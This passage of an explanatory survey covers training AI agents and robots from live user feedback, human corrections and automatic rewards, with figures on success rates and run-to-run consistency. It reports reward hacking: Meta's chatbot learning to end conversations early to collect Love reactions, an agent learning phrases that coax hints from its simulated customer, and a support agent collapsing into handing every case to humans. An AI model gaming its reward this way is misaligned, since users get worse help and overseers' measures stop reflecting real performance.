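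Zhao and colleagues compared the original system with two retrained versions. One was retrained on annotations people had made offline, in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and the other on the live annotations.

| | Original | Offline annotations | Live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
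| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the references people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correct responses | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

The last row reports correctness, which production studies rarely measure. Staff judged it by checking facts and compliance with policy. The share of incorrect responses fell from 14.9% to 11.8%, a drop of about a fifth. Retraining on offline annotations (middle column) produced more than half of that improvement, so most of the benefit came from retraining on human judgements at all, and a smaller part from collecting them live.

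Even that smaller part may be overstated. The test cases were the most recent tenth of the live data, so they probably resembled the live training data more than the offline data. Each retrained version also had new search models, and a reply based on better documents is more likely to be correct even if the writing model has learned nothing. The table therefore doesn't show how much the preference training contributed.

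A separate experiment suggests that training on preferences alone can do harm. Training on the drafts that staff had rated better or significantly better raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766, but lowered the overlap with human citations from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the preferred drafts that staff had also been willing to use, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation overlap was 0.137. InstructGPT similarly won most comparisons but invented more facts than its supervised version. Support workers have a reason to check a reply they are about to send to a customer, which may be why it helped to include their willingness to use a draft.

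In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%. Staff also used its drafts 4.5% more often. Zhao and colleagues give no baseline or confidence interval for that figure, and they don't describe randomly assigning staff or cases. They acknowledge that the study was short and covered only English, and that staff may tire of annotating.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

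The cleanest test of a live-feedback reward used a chatbot rather than a coding or support agent. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users attach to only about one message in 1,000. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

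Meta trained three versions that differed only in the weight on the Love reward. It randomly assigned users to them, and each version received at least a million prompts. This is close to a fair comparison, which most companies don't publish.

| Weight on Love reward | Love reactions per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | 0.72% |
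| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the lower weight (95% interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the higher one (19% to 37%). These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many. The interval for the lower weight only just excludes zero, so it might include zero after a correction.

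The table includes the word "bye" because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The trained models learned to end conversations early, and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Per million messages, that version received 280 more hearts than the baseline, and about 21,000 more of its messages contained "bye". Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

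The experiment is strong evidence that training a model on a reward from live users makes it behave in ways that earn more of that reward. It doesn't show that the model makes fewer errors, because Meta measured success in the live test by the same reaction it had trained on, and the helpfulness score fell.

### Other trials in production

Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, retrained a support agent on the agent's own failures. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team replaced an agent built on GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own. The team first trained this model on past conversations from the existing system, then let it handle part of the live traffic. An external AI model continuously checked its conversations for failures and classified each failure as the fault of the agent or of something else, such as a tool. When the agent was at fault, the system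 cut the conversation at the first wrong decision and wrote a corrected version of that step.

The agent's teacher was a copy of the same model that had seen the diagnosis and the correction. The agent made its own decision at the cut, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's. People approved each release, but an AI model made most of the judgements, so this counts as AI feedback on live failures under the definitions used here. Users' ratings were used only in the evaluation.

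Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the GPT-5.4 agent. These rates appear to come from simulated conversations. In live use, user satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below the old agent's to 1.7 points above it. Because the training did not reward satisfaction directly, this rise is better evidence of improvement than a rise in Meta's hearts.

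Jiang and colleagues also tried preference training on the same small set of corrections, but the agent collapsed into handing customers to a human immediately. It passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the method they chose. Ordinary supervised training on the corrections also collapsed. An agent that hands over every conversation makes few mistakes of its own, much like one that asks questions instead of editing code.

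Some companies can reward or measure an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks sales leads and learns from sales performance. In a 160-day A/B test, conversions rose by 4.7% in one Chinese province (p = 0.047) and by 8.7% in another (p = 0.002). Ranking leads is a much narrower task than conversation, but a completed sale is a more reliable sign of success than a click.

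Deployed agents can also be improved without live feedback. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that, in a live A/B test, a support agent developed with simulated customers resolved 4.9 percentage points more of its requests without human help than the agent it was compared with. That agent handled a different kind of request, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves.

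### Spread across tasks, users and runs

Live data give limited evidence of an agent's consistency, because a user normally sends each request once. In the Sequoia interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer's training, contrasted this with simulation, where a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which re-creates Tab's style of training with open software, had to change its training algorithm because the usual one compares several answers to the same input. When a live request fails, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent would fail on it every time or one time in ten. Cursor, Airbnb and Meta could have replayed saved requests to find out, but none reports having done so.

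Some of the trials do report differences between tasks. At Meta, Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026), on a marketing agent at the shopping site Taobao, gives more detail. It reports a separate result and 95% interval for each of five marketing scenarios, from two-week tests that assigned users at random.

Retraining only on recent cases can widen the performance gap between tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that, compared with training on new annotations alone, training on a mix of old and new ones made the top eight search results 8% more precise on older cases and 4% more precise even on recent cases. A support system trained only on this month's problems may get worse at last year's, and the loss would barely change its average performance on current traffic.

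Frequent retraining also adds a source of variation that a fixed model doesn't have. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks before and after an update, but the update breaks 5% of tasks and fixes another 5%. A user who repeats a task after the update has a one in ten chance of a different result, even if each version gives the same result every time. A test suite that checks only the overall score would pass the update. Cursor can update Composer several times a day, and it has not published how many tasks change from success to failure between checkpoints.

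## Robots trained on human corrections

A user can only complain about a coding agent's work, but someone watching a robot can take the controls and show it what to do next. Robotics researchers use these corrections to fix a weakness of robots that learn only by copying demonstrations.

### How one slip leads to another

In imitation learning, a model learns to copy an expert's recorded demonstrations. Experts make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. A robot that picks up a coffee filter at a slightly wrong angle is in a situation the demonstrations did not cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

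*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much harm a model's mistakes can do when it imitates an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the model departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of ε in the situations that the expert reaches. The model's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most εT². With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the limit is 25. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the limit would be εT, or 0.5.

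The damage from a slip depends on what happens after it. The table shows the number of wrong steps in a 50-step task when the average chance of a slip is 1% per step.

| After a slip | Average wrong steps | Standard deviation | Runs with no wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next step is normal | 0.5 | 0.7 | 61% |
| Steps stay wrong until a second slip cancels the first | 9.4 | 14.7 | 61% |
| All later steps are wrong | 10.9 | 16.2 | 61% |
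| All later steps are wrong, and slips happen only on the first step | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The second row matches an example that Ross and colleagues cite. The last row reaches the limit because a 50% chance of slipping on the first step still averages 1% per step over 50 steps. In the first three rows, the same share of runs goes wrong, but compounding makes those runs far worse, which raises both the average error and the spread.

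Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), first trains the model on demonstrations and then has it attempt the task. The expert says what they would have done in each situation the model reached. The team adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains the model on everything and repeats the process.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here ε is the model's error rate in situations from its own runs, and u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same ε and T as before, uTε is 0.5.

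Comparing 25 with 0.5 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The model's own runs include stranger situations than the expert's, so ε may be higher there. If even an expert could not complete the task after a mistake, u could be as high as 50, which would raise DAgger's limit to 25. Both figures are upper limits on an average, so neither predicts how many mistakes a particular robot will make.

### HIL-SERL: practice with a person at the controls

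*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a UC Berkeley system that combines human corrections with reinforcement learning. An operator first controls the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of the task completed and not completed. The team uses these to train a classifier that judges from camera images whether the task is complete, usually with over 95% accuracy. The robot earns a reward only when the classifier detects success. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

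The robot then practises while the operator watches. When it gets stuck or heads for a position it cannot recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse. The system adds these corrections to both the demonstration data and the data from the robot's own experience. Each training batch draws equally on the two sets, so a correction usually carries more weight than a movement the robot made on its own. The operator intervenes often at first and eventually not at all. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that carry the task through to success, because these make the system overestimate how well the robot was doing.

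For comparison, the team trained imitation models with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when to take over. These models had the same number of practice attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections, but they learned by copying the corrections. The team tested both systems 100 times per task, from varied starting positions, and HIL-SERL succeeded every time on all 12 tasks.

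| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Imitation success | Seconds per attempt, imitation and HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3, 4.8 |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7, 3.3 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4, 6.7 |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2, 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5, 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0, 2.4 |
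| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9, 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 20.3, 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1, 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1, 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | not reported |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9, 3.8 |

Imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%, but this includes the last two tasks, where corrections were impractical and the imitation models had only demonstrations. On the other ten tasks it averaged 54.2%. By the law of total variance, about 35% of the variance in those ten tasks was between tasks and 65% was between trials of the same task. HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial, so its results in these tests had neither kind of variance. At 95% confidence, 100 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% on any one task, and 1,200 are consistent with an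 average failure rate of up to about 0.25%.

Luo and colleagues also tested versions without corrections or without reinforcement learning, which helps to show where the gain came from.

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard part |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% |
| Imitation with corrections | 29% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% |
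| Reinforcement learning with corrections | 100% | 100% |

On these tasks, neither corrections nor reinforcement learning was enough alone. The dashboard robot may have failed without corrections because it rarely completed the task and so rarely earned a reward. But reinforcement learning reached 100% on pan-flipping without corrections, so the value of corrections depends on the task.

The trained robot got consistent results even when its movements varied. When it inserted a memory card, its movements varied a lot at first and much less near the slot. In the Jenga task, they hardly varied at all.

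There is less evidence on how the robot performs when conditions change. Luo and colleagues moved the motherboard during insertion and forced the robot's grippers open, and in the examples shown the robot adjusted or picked the object up again. They give no success rates for these tests, and acknowledge that they did not randomise conditions extensively or test in unstructured surroundings. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that methods like HIL-SERL do not explicitly address robustness to visual changes.

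Most tasks also took only a few seconds. In the longest test, HIL-SERL assembled the whole shelf in 10 out of 10 trials, while imitation did so in 1 out of 10. Scripted movements linked the stages, and the robot had two attempts at each stage. With only ten trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

### π∗0.6: learning from good and bad attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, has applied a similar combination to longer tasks. Its model π∗0.6 turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training method, RECAP, which builds on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

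For each new task, the team first trains the model on demonstrations. The robot then makes hundreds of attempts, and people label each one a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct mistakes. A second model, the value function, learns from all this data to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that will fail.

The value function lets the team judge individual actions, so they can trace a failed insertion back to the bad grip that caused it. Suppose the function predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 300. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its actions have an advantage of +50. If the robot had dropped the cup and the prediction had risen to 500, the advantage would be −150.

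RECAP labels each action's advantage as positive or negative, with the threshold usually set so that about 40% of the robot's recent actions are positive. It always labels human corrections positive. The model trains on all the data, including the failures, with the label as an extra input. In use, the model always receives the "positive" label, which steers it towards the better actions.

Amin and colleagues derive this method from a formula closely related to the reweighting formula in the first section. Unlike reweighting alone, corrections can add actions that the robot would not have tried.

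The next table compares π∗0.6 after RECAP with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Successes per hour | Failures | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | up 50% | few to begin with; final success above 90% | none reported separately |
| Fold varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | more than doubled | roughly halved; final success below 90% | over 2 hours in a new home |
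| Make a double espresso | more than doubled | roughly halved; final success above 90% | 13 hours |
| Assemble packaging boxes | doubled | fell; about 90% success at folding and at labelling | 59 boxes in a factory |

The increase in successes per hour comes largely from speed. If failures fell from 20% to 10% and every attempt took the same time, successes per hour would rise by only 12.5%. Box assembly slowed after the first round of RECAP but improved in the second.

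Physical Intelligence's own announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), describes the espresso results differently from the paper. It says that the robot made drinks for 18 hours, from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., and that the success rate more than doubled. With a final rate above 90%, more than doubling would put the starting rate below 50%, whereas halving the failures would put it above 80%.

The long runs show that the robots can keep working, but an uninterrupted run can still include failures, and neither account gives an error rate for these runs. A robot with a 10% chance of failing on each box would complete 59 boxes in a row without failing only about 0.2% of the time. Most failures in the box tests happened because the robot ran out of time, which is usually less harmful than breaking something.

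Reinforcement learning produced some of these gains without corrections. The T-shirt training consisted of two rounds of 300 attempts each by the robots, with no corrections. Another experiment tried to stop the model from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, which it often did when the shirt started in one particular position. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time under a strict standard. This is good evidence that the method can remove a systematic error, though the experiment tested only one shirt in one starting position.

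In each round, the box-assembly robot learned from 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. Amin and colleagues do not report results for a version trained without the corrections, so the contribution of each is unknown. They think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find new solutions, while unaided practice improves speed and finer details.

### Follow-ups in 2026

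In March 2026, Physical Intelligence published *RL Token*, which describes a method for practising only the hardest parts of a task. The large model stays fixed while a much smaller one learns on the robot. A penalty, like the drift penalty in RLHF, keeps the small model's actions close to those the large model generates.

A month later the company released π0.7, a single model for many tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claims that it performs as well as models trained for individual tasks. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, those models include the π∗0.6 models for laundry, espresso and boxes, and π0.7's training data includes failed and slow attempts, labeled by quality. If the claim is correct, what robots learn from practice may carry over into a general model. But Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait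 aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* points out that there is no common method for checking the results independently.

People also continue to correct robots after release. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence described robots that pack real orders in warehouses. People step in when the model has trouble, and their interventions become training data for the next version. These interventions keep many of the model's errors from reaching customers, so the quality of the packed orders is a poor measure of how often the model fails on its own.

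### Why visible success helps

These tasks suit human feedback partly because success is easy to see. Anyone can tell whether a box is folded, and HIL-SERL's classifier learned to recognise success from a few minutes of examples. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, often disagreed about which of two answers was better. When the criterion is clear, the reward is less likely to slightly favour plausible failures.

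Corrections also carry more information than ratings, because they show when something went wrong and what to do instead. A robotics team can put the shirt back and repeat the task hundreds of times, which is harder to do with live requests to a coding agent.

Some physical faults still can't be seen, such as damaged contacts on a memory card that looks correctly inserted. Luo and colleagues therefore checked a fully assembled motherboard by starting the computer. A robot's mistake can also be counted as part of a successful attempt if a person steps in and rescues the task. *WCM* (2026), which applies RECAP to another robot arm, therefore gives a large negative reward at the point of failure, even when a person then completes the task.

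## Tool-using agents trained and tested on repeated tasks

Researchers can give a software agent the same task many times by resetting the database between runs. This makes simulated customer service useful for measuring how training changes run-to-run variance, and some teams now report pass^k (the chance that all k runs of a task succeed) for agents they have trained. Almost none of this training uses human judgements. Most of the rewards come from automatic checks, so the results are direct evidence about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards but only indirect evidence about RLHF.

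### A simulated customer, a policy and a database

In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues, a language model plays the customer. Its script, which the agent can't see, describes who the customer is and what they want. The agent has a written policy, such as the rules for returning an order, and tools that read and change a database. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced, and checks what the agent told the customer.

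The agent can take any steps that lead to the right state, but it fails the task if it exchanges one wrong item, even when the rest of the exchange is correct. The original tasks cover a shop and an airline. Barres, Dong and colleagues revised both sets in *τ²-Bench* (2025) and added a telecom company, where the customer also has tools. An agent may have to talk the customer through changing a phone's settings instead of changing them itself.

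Both the agent's and the simulated customer's words usually vary between runs, so pass^k on these benchmarks measures how consistently an agent serves a customer who says things a little differently each time. Teams also use different models to simulate the customer, which makes their scores hard to compare.

### From 82% on one run to 56% on four

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2026) describes a way to generate practice tasks for tool-using agents. AI models write a business policy and turn it into rules that the database enforces. In one example, the agent needs a manager's approval to issue a ticket for a flight costing over $1,000. The models also create awkward starting points, such as an account one booking short of its limit, and then explore the database to find tasks that have a solution. This produced about 20,000 tasks in eight domains.

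The team trained two versions of Qwen3 32B. The supervised version was trained to imitate 20,000 successful conversations by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The reinforcement-learning version was trained to imitate about 3,000, then made eight attempts at each task. Training reinforced the attempts that ended better than the others and penalised any step that broke a rule or moved the database away from the target.

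On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the supervised version succeeded in 81.6% of single runs, but its pass^4 was only 56.1%. If it had an 81.6% chance of success on every task, pass^4 would be 0.816⁴, or about 44%. The measured figure is 12 points higher because the tasks differ in difficulty. When success rates differ between tasks, the average of their fourth powers is always higher than the fourth power of their average. For example, an agent that always solves one task and has a 60% chance on another has an average success rate of 80%, and 0.8⁴ is 41%. But its pass^4 is 100% on the first task and 13% on the second, which averages 56%.

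The size of the excess limits how much the agent's success rate can differ between tasks. Two extreme cases fit both published figures. In one, the agent always solves 46% of tasks and has a 66% chance of solving each of the others. In the other, it never solves 8% of tasks and has an 88% chance of solving each of the rest. Between-task variance is 19% of the total in the first case and 36% in the second, and every other mixture that fits falls between them. At least 64% of the variance was therefore between runs of the same task. This bound ignores sampling error, which matters with little more than 100 retail tasks. This agent is closer to Agent A in the first section than to Agent B.

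The reinforcement-learning version succeeded in 85.1% of single runs in retail. Zeng and colleagues chart pass^k, but in their discussion they give a pass^4 figure only for the supervised version. The higher average does not show which version is more consistent. If the reinforcement-learning version had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be 52%, below the supervised version's. If its variance were split between runs and tasks in the way the supervised version's probably is, its pass^4 would be about 63%. Only a figure clearly above 63% would suggest that it had become more consistent than its higher average implies.

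The supervised version is also the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of reinforcement learning, which started from the model trained on 3,000 conversations.

| Single-run success on τ²-bench, 32B model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 53.3% | 42.0% | 26.9% | 40.7% |
| After imitating 3,000 conversations | 65.3% | 50.8% | 71.9% | 62.7% |
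| After reinforcement learning as well | 85.1% | 64.7% | 88.6% | 79.5% |
| After imitating 20,000 conversations instead | 82.0% | 64.0% | 86.6% | 77.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the average by 17 points, but imitating more conversations did nearly as well. With the smaller 8B model, the average was 71.8% after reinforcement learning and 72.1% after imitation alone. But the gap between the best and worst fields was 27 points after reinforcement learning and 19 after imitation. The reinforcement-learning version did better than the imitation version on retail tasks and worse on airline tasks. There are only 50 airline tasks, so chance could explain part of that difference.

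### Learning the customer instead of the job

Even with an automatic check, an agent can still learn the habits of one simulated customer. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training two agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. The customer's wording had very little randomness for one agent (a temperature of 0.1) and much more for the other (1.0).

The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training than the agent with the more varied customer. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, however, the first agent's retail score peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply, though it did not decline with the customer the agent had trained on. The second agent eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

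The team thinks that the first agent learned phrases that drew hints or favourable replies from its simulated customer. Repeated tests with that customer would not have revealed the problem. Real customers vary far more than one language model does, so a high pass^k in simulation could overstate an agent's consistency in production.

### Other agents tested before and after training

Cho, Jeong and Park (2026), in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, used only supervised training. They generated conversations in which simulated users ask for one or two things at a time, because earlier simulations tended to finish the whole task in very few exchanges. After a 30-billion-parameter model was trained on these conversations, its telecom score rose from 22.8% to 42.1% and its retail score from 54.4% to 57.8%.

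Cho and colleagues also report higher pass^k in every field and conclude that the training made tool use more consistent. But pass^k normally rises with the average, so the higher figures alone don't support that conclusion. The team also built part of its training data from τ²-bench's own databases, so the test may have been easier than working for an unfamiliar business would be.

In *TopoCurate*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each task eight times and reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Before training, their 32B model succeeded in 25% of runs on the telecom tasks and solved 51% of those tasks at least once in eight runs. If it had a 25% chance on every task, it would have solved about 90% of them at least once. The model could therefore rarely or never solve nearly half of the tasks, and its errors on them were systematic.

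After supervised training on successful conversations by Claude Sonnet 4.5, those figures rose to 54% and 89%. The model now sometimes solved many tasks it had previously failed every time. This is a large improvement, but it can increase run-to-run variance, because results vary more on a task the model solves half the time than on one it always fails. The team favoured training conversations in which the agent recovered from a mistake, but this selection added only 2 points to the single-run score and 1 point to pass@8, so most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model.

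Many studies report only an average. In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to compare an agent's successes with its failures and find the skills it lacked. They then generated practice tasks for each skill, with automatic rewards. Their agent's success rate on retail and airline tasks rose from 32.9% to 48.2%. They tested the agent with the randomness in its word choice turned off, so the result can't show how the agent would vary in ordinary use.

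An AI model analyzed the agent's failures ten times and identified the same three weaknesses each time: reasoning about structured data, finishing every part of a request, and checking conditions before acting. Many of the agent's errors therefore had common causes that training could target, although an agent with one of these weaknesses might fail only some of the time.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

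Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that current reinforcement learning mostly makes models succeed more often on problems they could already solve. They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved more problems when each model had dozens or hundreds of attempts. The base models could already produce most of the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

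NVIDIA researchers replied with *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and periodically reset the model that the drift penalty compared it with. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that its base model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weak. On some mathematics tests, the range of problems the trained model could solve stayed the same or shrank.

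Another reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), questions the measure, because a model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When the researchers also required correct reasoning, the trained model kept its advantage at large numbers of attempts. The objection is weaker for programming problems with thorough tests, because a lucky guess rarely passes them.

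The two possibilities would affect an agent's errors differently. Suppose it has a 70% chance of solving each of 60 tasks and a 5% chance on each of 40 others. Training might make it reliable on the first group and either eliminate its rare successes on the second or teach it something about those tasks.

| | Before | Existing successes only (95% and 0%) | New ability as well (95% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
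| Success rate | 44% | 57% | 73% |
| pass^4 | 14% | 49% | 50% |
| pass@64 | 98.5% | 60% | practically 100% |
| Variance between runs | 0.145 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| Variance between tasks | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.073 |

Pass^4 is almost the same in the last two columns, although one agent can never solve 40 of the tasks and the other often solves them. If reinforcement learning mainly makes agents more reliable on tasks they can already solve, run-to-run variance should fall and the remaining errors should become systematic. If it teaches them to solve new tasks, variance may fall only a little, or even rise, because agents solve newly learned tasks only some of the time.

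The usual training algorithm for these agents favours tasks that the agent already solves sometimes. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which all three reinforcement-learning studies above use, makes several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same reward, none is reinforced. With eight attempts and a reward of 1 or 0, a task with a 50% chance of success produces both successes and failures 99% of the time, but a task with a 1% chance does so only 8% of the time. Rewards for partial progress weaken this effect, because two failed attempts can then score differently.

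The telecom results of Yang, Liu and colleagues fit the view of Yue and colleagues, but don't prove it. Imitating Claude raised the share of tasks the model could solve at least once in eight runs from 51% to 89%. Reinforcement learning then raised its single-run success rate from 54% to 78%, which is still below the 89% it could already solve in eight runs. To settle the question for this agent, we would need to know which tasks it solved after reinforcement learning and how often it had solved each one before.

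For a business, the dispute matters less when the agent can already solve nearly every task in at least some attempts. Zeng and colleagues report that their 32B model's pass@k approached 100% in telecom. Such an agent fails mostly by chance, so training that only made its existing successes more frequent would be enough to fix it.

### Two meanings of "lower variance"

Many reinforcement learning papers claim to reduce variance, but they often mean variance in the training updates. The algorithm estimates each update to the model from a small sample of attempts, so a different sample would give a different update. Reducing this variance usually makes training faster and steadier.

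Subtracting the average reward is one way to reduce this noise. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average squared reward, which largely determines the size of the noise, is 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 from every reward reduces it to 0.09. The expected update stays the same, so the agent learns the same thing from less data. The subtraction doesn't itself change the agent's behaviour, so the variance of its outcomes is still 0.09.

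Yang, Liu and colleagues choose practice tasks partly to get a clearer training signal, and estimate that their selection cuts training time by 30%. Such methods may produce a better agent, which may in turn be more consistent. But only repeated runs of the finished agent, not steadier training, can show whether it behaves more consistently.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Other methods change what the agent is trained to achieve. One of them deals with the errors of a learned reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), trained several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models tend to disagree about answers unlike those they learned from, so the team used disagreement as a sign that the reward was uncertain. The training score for an answer was

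average of the reward models' scores − λ × variance of those scores

where λ sets how strongly disagreement counts against an answer. Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 2.6 and 3.0. The second has the higher average, 1.3 against 1.0. With λ at 0.5, its penalised score is about 0.53, while the first answer still scores almost 1.0.

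The team used the set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model stands in for a human judge, and made a quarter of the training labels wrong. The penalty reduced over-optimisation, and the trained models did better than those trained on a single reward model. Adding a small drift penalty prevented over-optimisation without lowering average performance. The method needs more computing because the developer has to train and run several reward models.

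*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all of the reward models sometimes made the same mistake. If raters slightly prefer a plausible wrong answer, every reward model can learn that preference, and the penalty for disagreement between the models will be close to zero. The penalty also does not apply to variation between an agent's runs, so it does not directly make the agent consistent, though it might prevent training from making it consistently wrong.

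### Training on the worst outcomes

A developer can give rare disasters more weight by maximising the average reward over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as 5%, instead of over all outcomes. Statisticians call this average conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose a support agent receives a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a harmless failure and −5 for deleting a customer's account.

| | Successes | Harmless failures | Deleted accounts | Average reward | Average of the worst 5% |
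|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold agent | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.90 | −1.0 |
| Careful agent | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.88 | 0 |

Ordinary training would favor the bold agent, while training on the worst 5% would favor the careful one. In this invented case, avoiding the deleted accounts lowers the success rate by 7 percentage points.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). They trained models to continue text with a more positive tone or without toxic language, concentrating on the worst-scoring outputs. They report that the models avoided toxic outputs better than ordinary RLHF models and remained effective at the writing task. This suggests that the method need not lower average performance much, but continuing a paragraph is much simpler than handling a refund over many steps.

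An objective based on an agent's worst 5% of runs can be useless when the reward is pass-or-fail. If the agent fails 20% of the time, those runs all score 0, and they still would if it failed 10% of the time. Training would have no signal until the failure rate dropped below 5%. The developer therefore needs a reward that distinguishes a missed refund from a deleted account. The database check in τ-bench does not make this distinction.

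A developer who wants consistent successes could train for pass^k. If an agent's success rate on a task is q, its pass^k is q^k, and a small increase in q raises pass^k by k × q^(k−1) times as much. With k at 4, this factor is 2.9 for a task the agent solves 90% of the time and 0.11 for one it solves 30% of the time, so training gives the easier task 27 times as much weight. This makes sense if customers only value an agent they can depend on, but the agent may never learn the harder tasks, and its average success rate can be lower as a result.

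### Consistency across wordings and tools

An agent may also respond differently to the same task presented in another form. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same reasoning whether or not the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a user's suggested answer. They used the model's own responses to neutral prompts as targets, so they did not need correct answers. Training on one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with that cue, and by an average of 37% for other kinds of cue. But when the model's answer to the neutral prompt is wrong, this training teaches it to give the same wrong answer more consistently.

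For agents, the wording includes the names and descriptions of their tools. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) reports a test of AgentLM-7B, an agent trained to shop on a simulated website using two actions, "search" and "click". Renaming these actions "find" and "press" lowered the agent's average score from 78.9 to 5.5.

Their method gives every tool a neutral name, such as "function_01", so the agent has to read the descriptions. It then makes a second version of the tool list, with new names, a different order and a worse copy of each tool, such as one marked as deprecated. Training minimises

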